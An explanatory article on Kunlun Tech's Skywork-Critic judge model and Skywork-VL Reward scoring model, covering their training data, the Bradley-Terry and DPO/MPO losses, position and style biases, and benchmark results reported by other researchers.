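# Skywork-Critic and Skywork-VL Reward: Kunlun Tech's models for judging AI answers

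## What the Skywork judge and reward models do

Skywork-Critic and Skywork-VL Reward are AI models that assess the answers of other AI models. Skywork-Critic compares two written answers to the same question and picks the better one. Skywork-VL Reward gives a numerical score to a single answer, and the question may include an image. Skywork, the AI arm of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, published both models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

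Kunlun Tech started in 2008 making web games, listed on Shenzhen's ChiNext market in 2015 and invested in the browser company Opera, according to its *About Us* page. It began developing large AI models in 2022, and Skywork is its main model series.

### Why developers want a model that judges answers

Developers of language models constantly need to compare answers, whether to train a model towards better ones, remove bad examples from a dataset, or find out whether a new version beats the last one. People can make these comparisons, but slowly. If three people each spend three minutes on every pair of answers, testing each new version on 1,000 prompts takes 150 hours of work.

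On the model card for Skywork-Critic, the page that documents the model, Skywork calls hand-labelled data "very expensive to obtain" and reports having only a few hundred examples. Training sets for reward models are far larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected. At a minute per pair, checking them all by hand would take one person more than 300 working years. They considered even automatic labelling of the whole set too expensive, so they used models to pick out the pairs that needed rechecking.

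A program can check some answers without a judging model, for example by comparing the result of a sum with the known result or by running code against tests. Liu and colleagues accept such rule-based checks for mathematics and coding, but point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. No rule settles which of two explanations of a mortgage is clearer, or which of two refusals is more tactful. A judging model decides these questions in place of a person, and it inherits any flaws in the preferences in its training data.

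### A verdict or a number

A judge model is a language model that reads answers and writes a verdict on them. In an example from Skywork-Critic's model card, Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. Answer A divides 9 apples among three people and gets 3 each. Answer B leaves out Jane, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and then gives each person's share as 4. Skywork-Critic receives the question and both answers in one prompt, and the correct output is "A", which a script can extract.

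A reward model never sees the two answers together. It gets the question with one answer and returns a single number, higher for answers people are expected to prefer. The developer runs it once per answer and compares the results. Skywork uses the same apple problem to demonstrate its text-only reward models, and there the 8-billion-parameter model gives the right answer 13.69 and the wrong one −9.19. (Parameters are the same thing as weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

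In the research literature the verdict-writing kind goes by the name "generative" reward model and the scoring kind by "discriminative", as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, explain. The choice between them has practical consequences:

- **Cost.** To rank 16 answers to one prompt, a reward model needs 16 runs. A judge model that compares every pair needs 120, or 240 if the developer also swaps the order of each pair to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two answers trade places. A knockout tournament cuts the number to 15, but one bad verdict can then eliminate the best answer.
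- **Consistency.** Scores always produce a ranking. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Pairwise verdicts carry no such guarantee, and a judge model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- **Flexibility.** A judge model takes written instructions, so a developer can at least try asking it to ignore length or to explain itself. A reward model returns its number and nothing else, and its criteria are whatever it absorbed in training.

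### The Bradley-Terry rule

To train a reward model, developers need a way to connect scores with recorded choices, since their data contains no scores, only pairs in which somebody preferred one answer. The usual connection is a rule from statistics that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a strength of e^r, where r is its score, and sets the chance that A wins at A's share of the combined strength:

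P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss on every preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the rule converts the gap of 1 into a 0.73 probability that the chosen answer wins, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so the reversed pair has almost three times the effect of the correctly ordered one (0.73 against 0.27), and a pair the model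 already separates correctly by a wide margin has almost none.

Both Skywork-VL Reward and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models use this loss. It doesn't naturally handle ties, so Wang and colleagues left out of their training data any pairs of answers that were equal or nearly equal in quality.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change any probability or loss. This holds even if the added amount varies from one prompt to the next, so training does not force a score of 5 on a geometry question to mean the same as a score of 5 on a request for a poem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss teaches relative ranking and does not calibrate absolute scores.

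Skywork's own examples show that scores from different models aren't on the same scale. On the apple problem, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 13.69 and the wrong one −9.19, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave them 0.56 and −8.5. A developer using a pass mark of 5 would have accepted the right answer with the smaller model and rejected it with the larger one, even though both models ranked it first. Very small gaps between scores can also be unreliable. In Skywork's sample code for Skywork-VL Reward, one answer to a chart question scores 23.89, or 23.76 if the user switches on a faster way of computing the same thing. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 0.13 between two answers means the higher-scoring one has only a 53% chance of being preferred.

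A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. The model has learned what people (or the models standing in for them) preferred, and correctness is only one part of that. Wang and colleagues show two answers to a geometry problem that both arrive at the right option, but one scores 5.86 and the other −15.5. They attribute the difference to redundant second-guessing in the lower-scoring answer.

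### How the verdicts reach another model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which changes no model weights. A model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This takes N times the computation for every question.

Another route turns verdicts into training data. A model writes two answers, a judge model or reward model decides which is better, and the result is a new preference pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can then train on such pairs without a separate reward model in the training loop. Its loss has the same shape as the one above, with a substitute for the score:

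loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training began, and β is a constant, often around 0.1, that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The model therefore learns to favour the kind of answer the judge picked, and the judge does not need to run during training. The main use that Skywork demonstrates for Skywork-Critic is selecting pairs for DPO. Skywork-VL Reward has been used in a similar way for Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for vision-language models, which take images as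 well as text and answer in text.

In reinforcement learning, the model in training repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores stand in for human preferences. Many such algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Errors that favor some answers over others still affect training. If the reward model overrates long answers, thousands of rounds of training will produce a model that writes needlessly long ones.

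The added complexity may not always help. *RewardBench 2*, a paper on testing reward models, mentions reports that simpler direct methods, such as DPO, work better in many cases. Those methods still need someone or something to label which answer in each pair is better.

### The releases and their licences

Skywork's text-only reward models came out in September 2024. Skywork (2024) first uploaded the 8-billion-parameter version on September 5, and the series also included a 27-billion-parameter version. Skywork-Critic dates from the same month and comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. By October Skywork had retrained the reward models on a cleaned dataset and labelled them v0.2.

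Skywork next extended its reward models to images with Skywork-VL Reward. Skywork (2025) says the weights were released on April 24, 2025 and the technical report appeared on arXiv on May 12, which is why the model is usually dated to May. On July 4, Skywork (2025) released Skywork-Reward-V2, eight text-only reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The release included no new judge model. On its organisation page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Skywork lists both generations of Skywork-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward under reward modelling, along with a model that scores the separate steps of a solution. Skywork-Critic is not on that list, though its own page still exists.

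| | Skywork-Critic | Skywork-VL Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Meta) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) |
| Size | 8 or 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters (8.29 billion by Hugging Face's count) |
| Input | A prompt and two text answers | A prompt, an optional image and one answer |
| Output | A letter naming the better answer; the 70B model can also rate one answer from 1 to 5, with reasons | One number |
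| Licence | Skywork Community License | MIT |

The models' licences differ. The MIT licence appears in a mirror site's copy of the README for Skywork-VL Reward. It lets people use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. To download the model from the official page, users must first log in and share their contact details.

The Skywork Community License is the company's own, and Hugging Face lists the smaller Critic's licence as "other". The licence permits commercial use on its terms, and Skywork states on another model's card that commercial users need not apply for permission. On the Critic card, Skywork also asks users not to use the model for activities that threaten "national or societal security", and not to put it into internet services without a security review. Both Critic models derive from Llama 3.1, so a company planning to deploy one should also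 read Meta's licence.

### Which model fits which job

Skywork-VL Reward is the only one of these models that can process an image included in a question. It also accepts plain text, but developers who work only with text have little reason to choose it over Skywork-Reward-V2, whose smallest versions run on very modest hardware.

Skywork-Critic suits the narrower task of choosing between two text answers, whether to build preference pairs or to compare two versions of a chatbot. The 8B model can do this on a single good graphics card. The 70B model needs several cards, because its weights take up about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. Rating one answer on its own requires the 70B model, because Skywork found that models of the smaller size struggled to do this reliably.

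Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection call for a reward model because both need a score for every answer, and a letter naming the better of two answers is an awkward substitute. All of the reward models are poorly suited to a fixed quality threshold, such as "publish anything above 10", unless the developer first checks against human ratings what a 10 means for that model and kind of prompt.

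## Training Skywork-Critic and using it to compare answers

Skywork turned Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models into judges by instruction tuning, which shows a model a prompt with a target reply and makes that reply more likely. For a comparison, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the target reply is a verdict. The judge's preferences therefore depend on who or what supplied the verdicts.

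Skywork lists four kinds of training data on the model card: public preference pairs and critiques, a small amount of in-house human-labelled data, deliberately flawed answers, and ordinary chat data. It does not disclose the proportions.

### The public preference pairs

Most of the public sources that Skywork names belong to a set of about 80,000 preference pairs, which the company also used to train its first reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) built this set by pooling seven public datasets, with about 378,000 pairs in total, and cutting them down to 81,973.

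| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, a reward model |

Language models wrote both answers in at least 91% of these pairs and picked the better one in 83%. So Skywork-Critic learned mostly from the choices of earlier models, especially ArmoRM.

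Magpie gave a Llama model only the opening of a chat, and the model wrote a user's question and then answered it. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer.

Magpie made up about 93% of the original pool, so Liu and colleagues cut it the most. They ranked its pairs by the average of the two scores, then kept the top 30% in maths, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. Ranking by the average favours pairs in which both answers are good. A pair scoring 0.9 and 0.7 ranks above a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1, even though the worse answer is easier to identify in the second pair. Nearly half of the remaining Magpie pairs are maths problems, and another 14% are about code.

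ArmoRM also often scored answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B dataset and 0.05 from every score in one of the 70B datasets. This changed which pairs were selected but could not change which answer in a pair counted as better, because both scores dropped by the same amount. Any mistakes ArmoRM made in ranking answers within the selected pairs therefore went into the training data.

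The smaller sources cover weaknesses that Magpie doesn't target. In OffsetBias, the rejected answers look polished but contain specific errors, so length and fluency are poor guides to the right verdict. WildGuardMix covers safety, and Liu and colleagues turned it into pairs in which a refusal wins if the request is harmful and a helpful answer wins if it is harmless. They used only adversarial requests, which are written to be hard to classify, because an early version of their reward model already handled the plain ones. Training on all the adversarial pairs damaged the model's general judgement more than it improved safety, so they kept only the pairs that the earlier model had already judged correctly. This left out the hardest safety cases.

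The filtering seems to have helped. Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on the smaller set scored about one point higher on RewardBench than the same models trained on all 378,000 pairs. Skywork has published no equivalent test for Skywork-Critic. The Critic model card names v0.1 of the set, which has a contamination problem that makes Skywork-Critic's RewardBench scores harder to interpret.

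Skywork added public collections of critiques to these pairs, such as Open-Critic-GPT.

### Human labels and deliberately bad answers

Skywork's own annotators compared pairs of answers and rated single answers on several qualities, giving a reason for each rating. They produced a few hundred examples, all in Chinese.

Synthetic data is far cheaper because nobody has to label it. A developer who starts with a good answer and makes a worse one already knows which is better. Skywork made the worse answers in two ways, using an approach similar to that of Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator.

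One way to produce the worse answer in a training pair is to have a model write a similar question and answer that instead. For example, if the original question is how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, the model might change it to a wool carpet. Its answer can be fluent and detailed but mostly useless for the shirt. Pairs like this teach the judge to check whether an answer addresses what the user asked. The label can be wrong if the two questions are too similar, since good advice for a cotton shirt may also work for a linen one.

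The other way is to plant a small error in a good answer. A correct answer might say that a 15% tip on an $80 meal is $12, making $92 in total. The altered version is identical except that it gives the total as $90. The two answers have almost the same length, tone and layout, so the judge can only tell which is correct by checking the sum.

Skywork also included chat about critiques in the training data, because a model trained only to write verdicts can lose its ability to hold a conversation.

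### Running a comparison

Skywork-Critic compares two answers using a fixed prompt with the question and both answers pasted in. The model is told to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, and to reply with only "A" or "B".

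The wording of Skywork's prompt is close to that of the default prompt for MT-Bench, an older chatbot test, as reprinted in *The Comparative Trap* (2024). MT-Bench's prompt also allows "C" for a tie, but Skywork's doesn't, so the judge has to pick a winner even if the two answers are identical.

Skywork's sample code uses greedy decoding, so the model always writes the most probable next piece of text instead of sampling at random. The same input therefore gives the same verdict, barring small numerical differences between machines. But the output doesn't show how close the decision was, because the model prints the same verdict whether it gives "A" a probability of 51% or 99%.

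Greedy decoding does not reduce position bias, because a biased judge will repeat the same verdict. A careful user therefore runs every comparison twice and swaps the answers the second time. In the model card's apple problem, answer A correctly gives 3 apples each and answer B gives 4. A consistent judge returns "A" on the first run and "B" on the second, because the correct answer has moved. If the letter stays the same, the judge has chosen by position, and the user should discard the pair.

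Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, made the same check in JETTS, their benchmark for judge models, but counted a flipped verdict as a tie. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, noticed position bias in judge models and averaged their accuracy over both orders. Averaging works for measuring a judge, but discarding the flipped pairs is safer for training data. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in both orders for 80 pairs out of 100, picks the worse answer in both orders for 10, and flips on the other 10. Its average accuracy is 85%. Without the flipped pairs, 80 of the remaining 90 labels are correct, or 89%. The 10 consistent mistakes stay in the data because swapping the order can't detect them.

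Users should also keep to Skywork's prompt, because the company trained the model on a fixed template. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) reports that Skywork's judge scores well on RewardBench but can no longer follow the instructions of other common evaluation sets. Its successor, *CompassJudger-2* (2025), gives the 70B Critic 70.3% accuracy on the JudgerBenchV2 test, against 78.0% for its own 7-billion-parameter judge. Both papers promote a competing model, but one would expect training on a single template to reduce flexibility.

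### Turning verdicts into DPO pairs

If the verdict stays the same after the two answers are swapped, the developer can easily turn it into training data for DPO by storing the prompt, the winning answer as "chosen" and the losing answer as "rejected". For the apple problem, the answer of 3 is stored as "chosen" and the answer of 4 as "rejected".

The record shows only which answer the judge preferred, not by how much. Standard DPO therefore can't distinguish a pair in which one answer is slightly clearer from a pair in which one answer is dangerous nonsense. If the judge preferred the worse answer, training pushes the model towards it.

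### Rating one answer at a time

Skywork uses only the 70B model to rate single answers. The prompt for this is in Chinese, like the human-labelled examples. In it, Skywork asks the model to assess the answer's usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, safety and other qualities, and then give an overall score from 1 to 5.

On the apple problem, the model scores the right answer 5 and the wrong answer 4. Its explanation points out that Jane should have divided by three and works out that each person gets 3 apples. But it also praises the wrong answer as useful, relevant and detailed, and misses the unexplained jump from 4.5 to 4. The model seems to treat accuracy as one of six qualities, when it should almost entirely determine the score for an arithmetic problem.

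The two scores are still in the correct order, so they would produce the right DPO pair. But a developer who tried to filter out wrong answers by keeping only those answers rated 4 or above would keep this one.

Skywork itself warns that single rating "might not be particularly strong" because it had so few human labels. Other judge models are lenient too. Zhou and colleagues had other judge models rate ten answers to the same question and found that they often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of them. The most lenient judges consistently rated all ten equally high, so their ratings were no help in choosing one.

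### How it performed for other researchers

Published cases of outsiders using Skywork-Critic to label or filter training data are hard to find. Other researchers have mostly tested it, and two of their tests are close to real use.

JETTS tests judges at best-of-N selection, with ten answers to each question: one default answer that a model writes by greedy decoding and nine that it writes by random sampling. The judge compares all 45 possible pairs in both orders, which takes 90 runs, and the answer with the most wins is the pick. Zhou and colleagues then calculate how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

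h = (p_judge − p_default) / (p_best − p_default)

Here p_judge is the average performance of the answers the judge picks, p_default is the average performance of the default answers, and p_best is the performance a perfect judge would achieve. A judge whose picks do no better than the default answers scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The 70B Critic scored 0.177 on average across eight datasets and the models that answered them. This was the highest score of the ten judges, and it beat the best reward model tested, which scored 0.113. The 8B Critic scored 0.039, and picking at random scored −0.193. Zhou and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor Skywork, since they work at Salesforce, which makes the competing SFR-Judge models.

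The judge sometimes adds little, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems like the one about Jane's apples, the default answers of Llama 3.1 8B were right 85.7% of the time. With the 70B Critic choosing among ten answers, accuracy rose to 91.4% out of a possible 96.4%, an h of 0.53. But taking the most common final answer among the ten gave 90.8% with no judge at all. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, the Critic raised the same model's accuracy from 24.7% to 29.8%, when a perfect judge would have reached 53.5%.

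Coding was harder still, and most judges picked programs that were worse on average than the default. The 70B Critic did better when it judged programs line by line as the model wrote them, and was the only judge to give a statistically significant improvement in that test. For maths, a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps beat every judge at the line-by-line task.

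JETTS also gives a reason to be careful with the smaller Critic. The 8B and 70B models are only about four points apart on RewardBench, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs often come from different models, so a judge can go by formatting and style. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same model and look much alike. A developer who builds DPO pairs from one model's own answers faces the same difficulty and should probably use the 70B Critic.

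Jin and colleagues built the other test, which covers chatbots that search for documents and answer from what they find. They used four commercial models to rate answers, made 1,485 preference pairs, and tested 45 judges and reward models on them. The 70B Critic came first with 78.3% accuracy, and the 8B Critic came seventh with 71.0%. The Llama models scored 65.0% and 55.2% before Skywork's training, so the training added about 13 points for the larger model and 16 for the smaller.

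The gains were uneven. On pairs that test for harmful answers, the larger model's score rose from 50.6% to 91.6%, which fits the refusal pairs in Skywork's training data. On questions where the documents lacked the answer and the chatbot should have declined to guess, it scored 74.2%, no better than the original Llama's 74.7%. It was weakest at checking citations sentence by sentence, where it scored 68.1%. The 8B Critic scored 57.9% on that task, and guessing would get 50%.

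## Training Skywork-VL Reward and using it to align another model

Skywork-VL Reward also learns from preference pairs, but about 70% of its pairs include an image. Images make labelling harder because the judge has to check an answer's claims about the picture as well as its reasoning. Skywork used human judges for science and mathematics problems, and other AI models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, for almost everything else.

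### From three public datasets to 190,000 pairs

Wang and colleagues combined three public datasets and later added one of their own.

| Source | Size before filtering | Images | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-113k | 113,000 examples | Yes | GPT-4o |
| Skywork's 80K set, v0.2 | About 80,000 pairs | No | Mostly ArmoRM |
| RLAIF-V | 83,132 pairs | Yes | AI models |
| Skywork's in-house set | About 50,000 pairs | Yes | People |

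They removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the public sets. They also dropped pairs that were tied, or whose label looked doubtful when compared with GPT-4o's judgement. About 200,000 pairs remained.

They then trained a first reward model on these pairs and used it to score them all. If the chosen answer scored low, or only slightly above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement. This stage produced 150,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues do not say what cut-off scores they used, how many answers GPT-4o rewrote or why the set shrank by 50,000 pairs.

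Suppose the question is how many people in a photo are wearing hats. The chosen answer is three, the rejected answer is four, and their scores are almost equal. GPT-4o then writes a replacement for the chosen answer. This makes the pair clearer if GPT-4o counts correctly, but a miscount would train the reward model to prefer a wrong answer that is more polished. Wang and colleagues don't describe any check on the rewritten answers.

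Rewriting only the chosen answers also lets a reward model lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's style, which always belongs to the winner in the rewritten pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, avoided model-written answers in their training pairs for this reason. When they tried pairing human captions with a model's captions of the same images, the reward model scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would get about 50%. It had apparently learned to recognise who wrote a caption instead of whether the caption was true. Skywork's data is far more varied, so the effect is probably much weaker there, but nobody has measured it.

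The in-house set covers mathematics (35.4%), physics (24.6%), chemistry (20.2%), biology (14.7%) and a few other subjects. Skywork's annotators compared long, reasoning-style answers for correctness and quality of reasoning. Skywork R1V, the company's own vision-language reasoning model, wrote 47.4% of the answers directly from the image. For the rest, a model from the InternVL series described the image in words, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, solved the problem from the description. DeepSeek-R1 therefore lacked any detail the description left out, such as an angle marked on a diagram.

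The final training set has about 190,000 pairs, though its two parts add up to 200,000. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. People judged roughly a quarter of the set directly. Almost all of the rest passed through a filter that used GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the largest public source and an unknown number of the winning answers. If GPT-4o consistently misreads a type of chart, Skywork-VL Reward has probably learned to reward the same misreading.

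### Turning a chatbot into a scorer

Skywork started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and an adapter converts those into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that carries information about the text so far, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token.

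Wang and colleagues removed this final layer and attached a much smaller one that outputs a single number:

score = w · h_last + b

Here h_last is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and training sets the values of w and b. The language model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the whole answer.

Li and colleagues trained a similar small scoring layer on Qwen3-VL models without changing the models themselves, and got the best results by reading hidden states 4 to 12 layers below the top. For the 4-billion-parameter model, using a lower layer instead of the top one added 5.8 percentage points on the benchmark they used to pick the layer. Skywork may lose less by reading from the top layer, because it also trains the language model, which can learn to move useful information there.

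Skywork froze the image encoder during training, to preserve what it had learned from a huge number of images, and trained only the adapter, the language model and the scoring layer. If the encoder doesn't capture a faint axis label, training on more preference pairs won't fix that. Users can make the problem worse by allowing too few tokens per image. The default settings allow up to 16,384, and on the model card Skywork suggests a range of 256 to 1,280 as one way to reduce computation. That range is probably fine for a photo of a dog, but risky for a dense spreadsheet.

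Skywork trained the model in two stages with the Bradley-Terry loss:

- **Images only.** The model went through the image pairs twice, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.
- **Text added.** Skywork then mixed in text-only pairs for another two passes, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The learning rate controls how much the model's weights change with each batch of examples. Lowering it tenfold presumably helped the model learn from text without losing what it had learned from images. Wang and colleagues report no runs that skip a stage or leave out the GPT-4o rewriting, so it isn't clear how much each stage or the rewriting contributes.

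### Two correct answers, 21 points apart

The geometry problem mentioned earlier, on which two correct answers scored 5.86 and −15.5, asks for the area of a sector of a circle. The sector has an angle of 10 degrees and a radius of 3 inches, and the options are π/6, π/4, 3π/5 and 9π/10. The area is:

10/360 × π × 3² = π/4

This is option B, which both answers choose. Their scores differ by 21.36, which under the Bradley-Terry rule means odds of about 1.9 billion to one that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Those odds are absurd for two correct solutions to a school problem.

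The low-scoring answer contains the word "wait" about a dozen times. It brings up the formula for radians, drops it, and converts all four options to decimals before arriving at B. In a note beside the score, Skywork blames the redundant "wait". But the high-scoring answer also runs to several hundred words and contains "wait" four times, though it ends with a short, clean solution.

Wang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model is sensitive to the quality of reasoning and not just to the final answer. They may be right, since an answer that keeps doubting correct steps is worse to read and may reflect weaker reasoning. But the model would produce the same scores if it only penalised hesitant wording or rewarded a neat closing summary. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because the two answers are similarly long.

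Their other example also fails to show the model choosing a correct answer over a wrong one. Both answers correctly name Nigeria as the country with the longest bar in a chart of extreme poverty. The answer that lists the percentages once scores 7.53, and the one that repeats them at the end scores −10.36.

A better test would set style against correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran one on five text-only reward models, including three from Skywork-Reward-V2. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, almost three times as long. A reward model that judges correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did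 so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also tested hesitation by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included this phrase. They did not test Skywork-VL Reward, but the result makes a penalty on the word "wait" plausible.

Anyone with the model could run a small version of this test on the sector problem by deleting every "wait" from the low-scoring answer, leaving the mathematics unchanged, and seeing how far the score rises. They could also write a tidy solution that ends in π/6. If that solution scored higher than the rambling one that ends in π/4, the model would be rewarding style over correctness. Repeating these tests on a few hundred problems would show whether the results hold generally.

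Results from Skywork's earlier text models give another reason to check. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the better and worse answers. The 27-billion-parameter v0.2 model, trained on the same 80K text set that went into Skywork-VL Reward, scored 88.9% on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, it scored 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

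### How Mixed Preference Optimization works

Skywork's main evidence that the scores are useful comes from training another model with MPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a separate team based mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced this method in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* because reasoning step by step could make vision-language models less accurate. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images, when it answered directly, but 56.8% when it reasoned step by step first.

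DPO improved the model's accuracy but damaged its writing: 16.4% of its responses were gibberish or so repetitive that no final answer could be extracted. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer. The loss can therefore fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the chosen answer. For example, with β at 0.1, halving the probability of the chosen answer and cutting that of the rejected answer to a quarter lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66.

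MPO adds two more losses. For any answer y, let s(y) measure how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

s(y) = β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The three losses are then:

preference loss = −log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) )

quality loss = −log σ( s(chosen) − δ ) − log σ( δ − s(rejected) )

generation loss = −log π(chosen) / (number of tokens in the chosen answer)

The preference loss is standard DPO. The quality loss scores each answer separately, pushing the chosen answer above a moving average δ and the rejected one below it. The generation loss trains the model to write the chosen answer by penalizing any drop in that answer's probability. Wang, Chen and colleagues add the losses with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1. With MPO, 0.3% of responses were unusable, compared with 0.4% for DPO plus the generation loss, so most of the improvement came from the generation loss.

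MPO itself needs no reward model. For questions with a known answer, Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled many solutions and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. For open questions, they cut a model's answer in half and had the model finish it without seeing the image. The original became the chosen answer and the new version the rejected one. This second method reduced hallucinations about as well as RLAIF-V, at 57.5% of the cost. In RLAIF-V, a model splits an answer into claims and checks each one.

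The method produced about 3 million pairs, and training on them raised InternVL2-8B's MathVista score to 67.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Training on the chosen answers alone reached 64.2%.

### The MathVista experiment

Skywork made the pairs with a reward model instead of these methods. Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to generate preference data, trained a vision-language reasoning model on it with MPO, and repeated the process with two general-purpose models as scorers.

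| Scorer used for MPO | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| None (before MPO) | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 71.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.5% |

The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct is the most useful because Skywork built its reward model from that model. Preferences from Qwen produced a gain of 2.0 points, and those from Skywork's reward model produced 4.3. So Skywork's training seems to have added 2.3 points, but a model never trained as a scorer produced nearly half of the total gain.

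This kind of test can show what a reward benchmark misses. Li and colleagues retrained one of their scoring layers on a captioning model's own mistakes. Using the retrained layer to pick the best of several captions reduced hallucinated objects, even though the layer's scores fell on every reward benchmark they tried.

Still, the evidence is limited, because Skywork trained only one model and tested it on one benchmark. Developers usually report MathVista on a set of 1,000 questions, where the lead over InternVL3-8B would be 17 questions, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. They also don't say how many pairs they used or how they got preferences from Qwen and InternVL, which normally write text instead of scores. A poor prompt could have lowered the results for those two. And since MathVista scores only the final answer, the result doesn't show whether the trained model's explanations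 became sounder or only better presented.

### Inside Skywork R1V2

The model in this experiment became Skywork R1V2, a 38-billion-parameter vision-language model for reasoning. *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes using the reward model twice, once for MPO and again for reinforcement learning.

They compare MPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on a wider range of tests. MPO did much better on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems without images (79.0% against 70.0%), and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad science and maths problems (60.6% against 54.6%). On MathVista, MPO led by only one point, 73.5% to 72.5%. The hallucination rate was 8.7% with MPO and 12.1% with supervised fine-tuning, though the same report elsewhere gives the second figure as 18.4%. These results support the MPO recipe as a whole, but they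 don't show how much the reward model contributed, because no other scorer was tried.

Chris and colleagues also report that MPO greatly reduced repetitive reasoning and overthinking. They give no figure, but one would expect this from a scorer that penalizes answers full of "wait". The penalty is useful for a model that tends to ramble, but it could also make the model less likely to revisit a step that is wrong.

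For reinforcement learning, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. The reward has three parts:

reward = rule score + Skywork-VL Reward score + format score

The rule score covers what a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Chris and colleagues added the reward model so that the focus on reasoning would not make the model being trained less useful in general.

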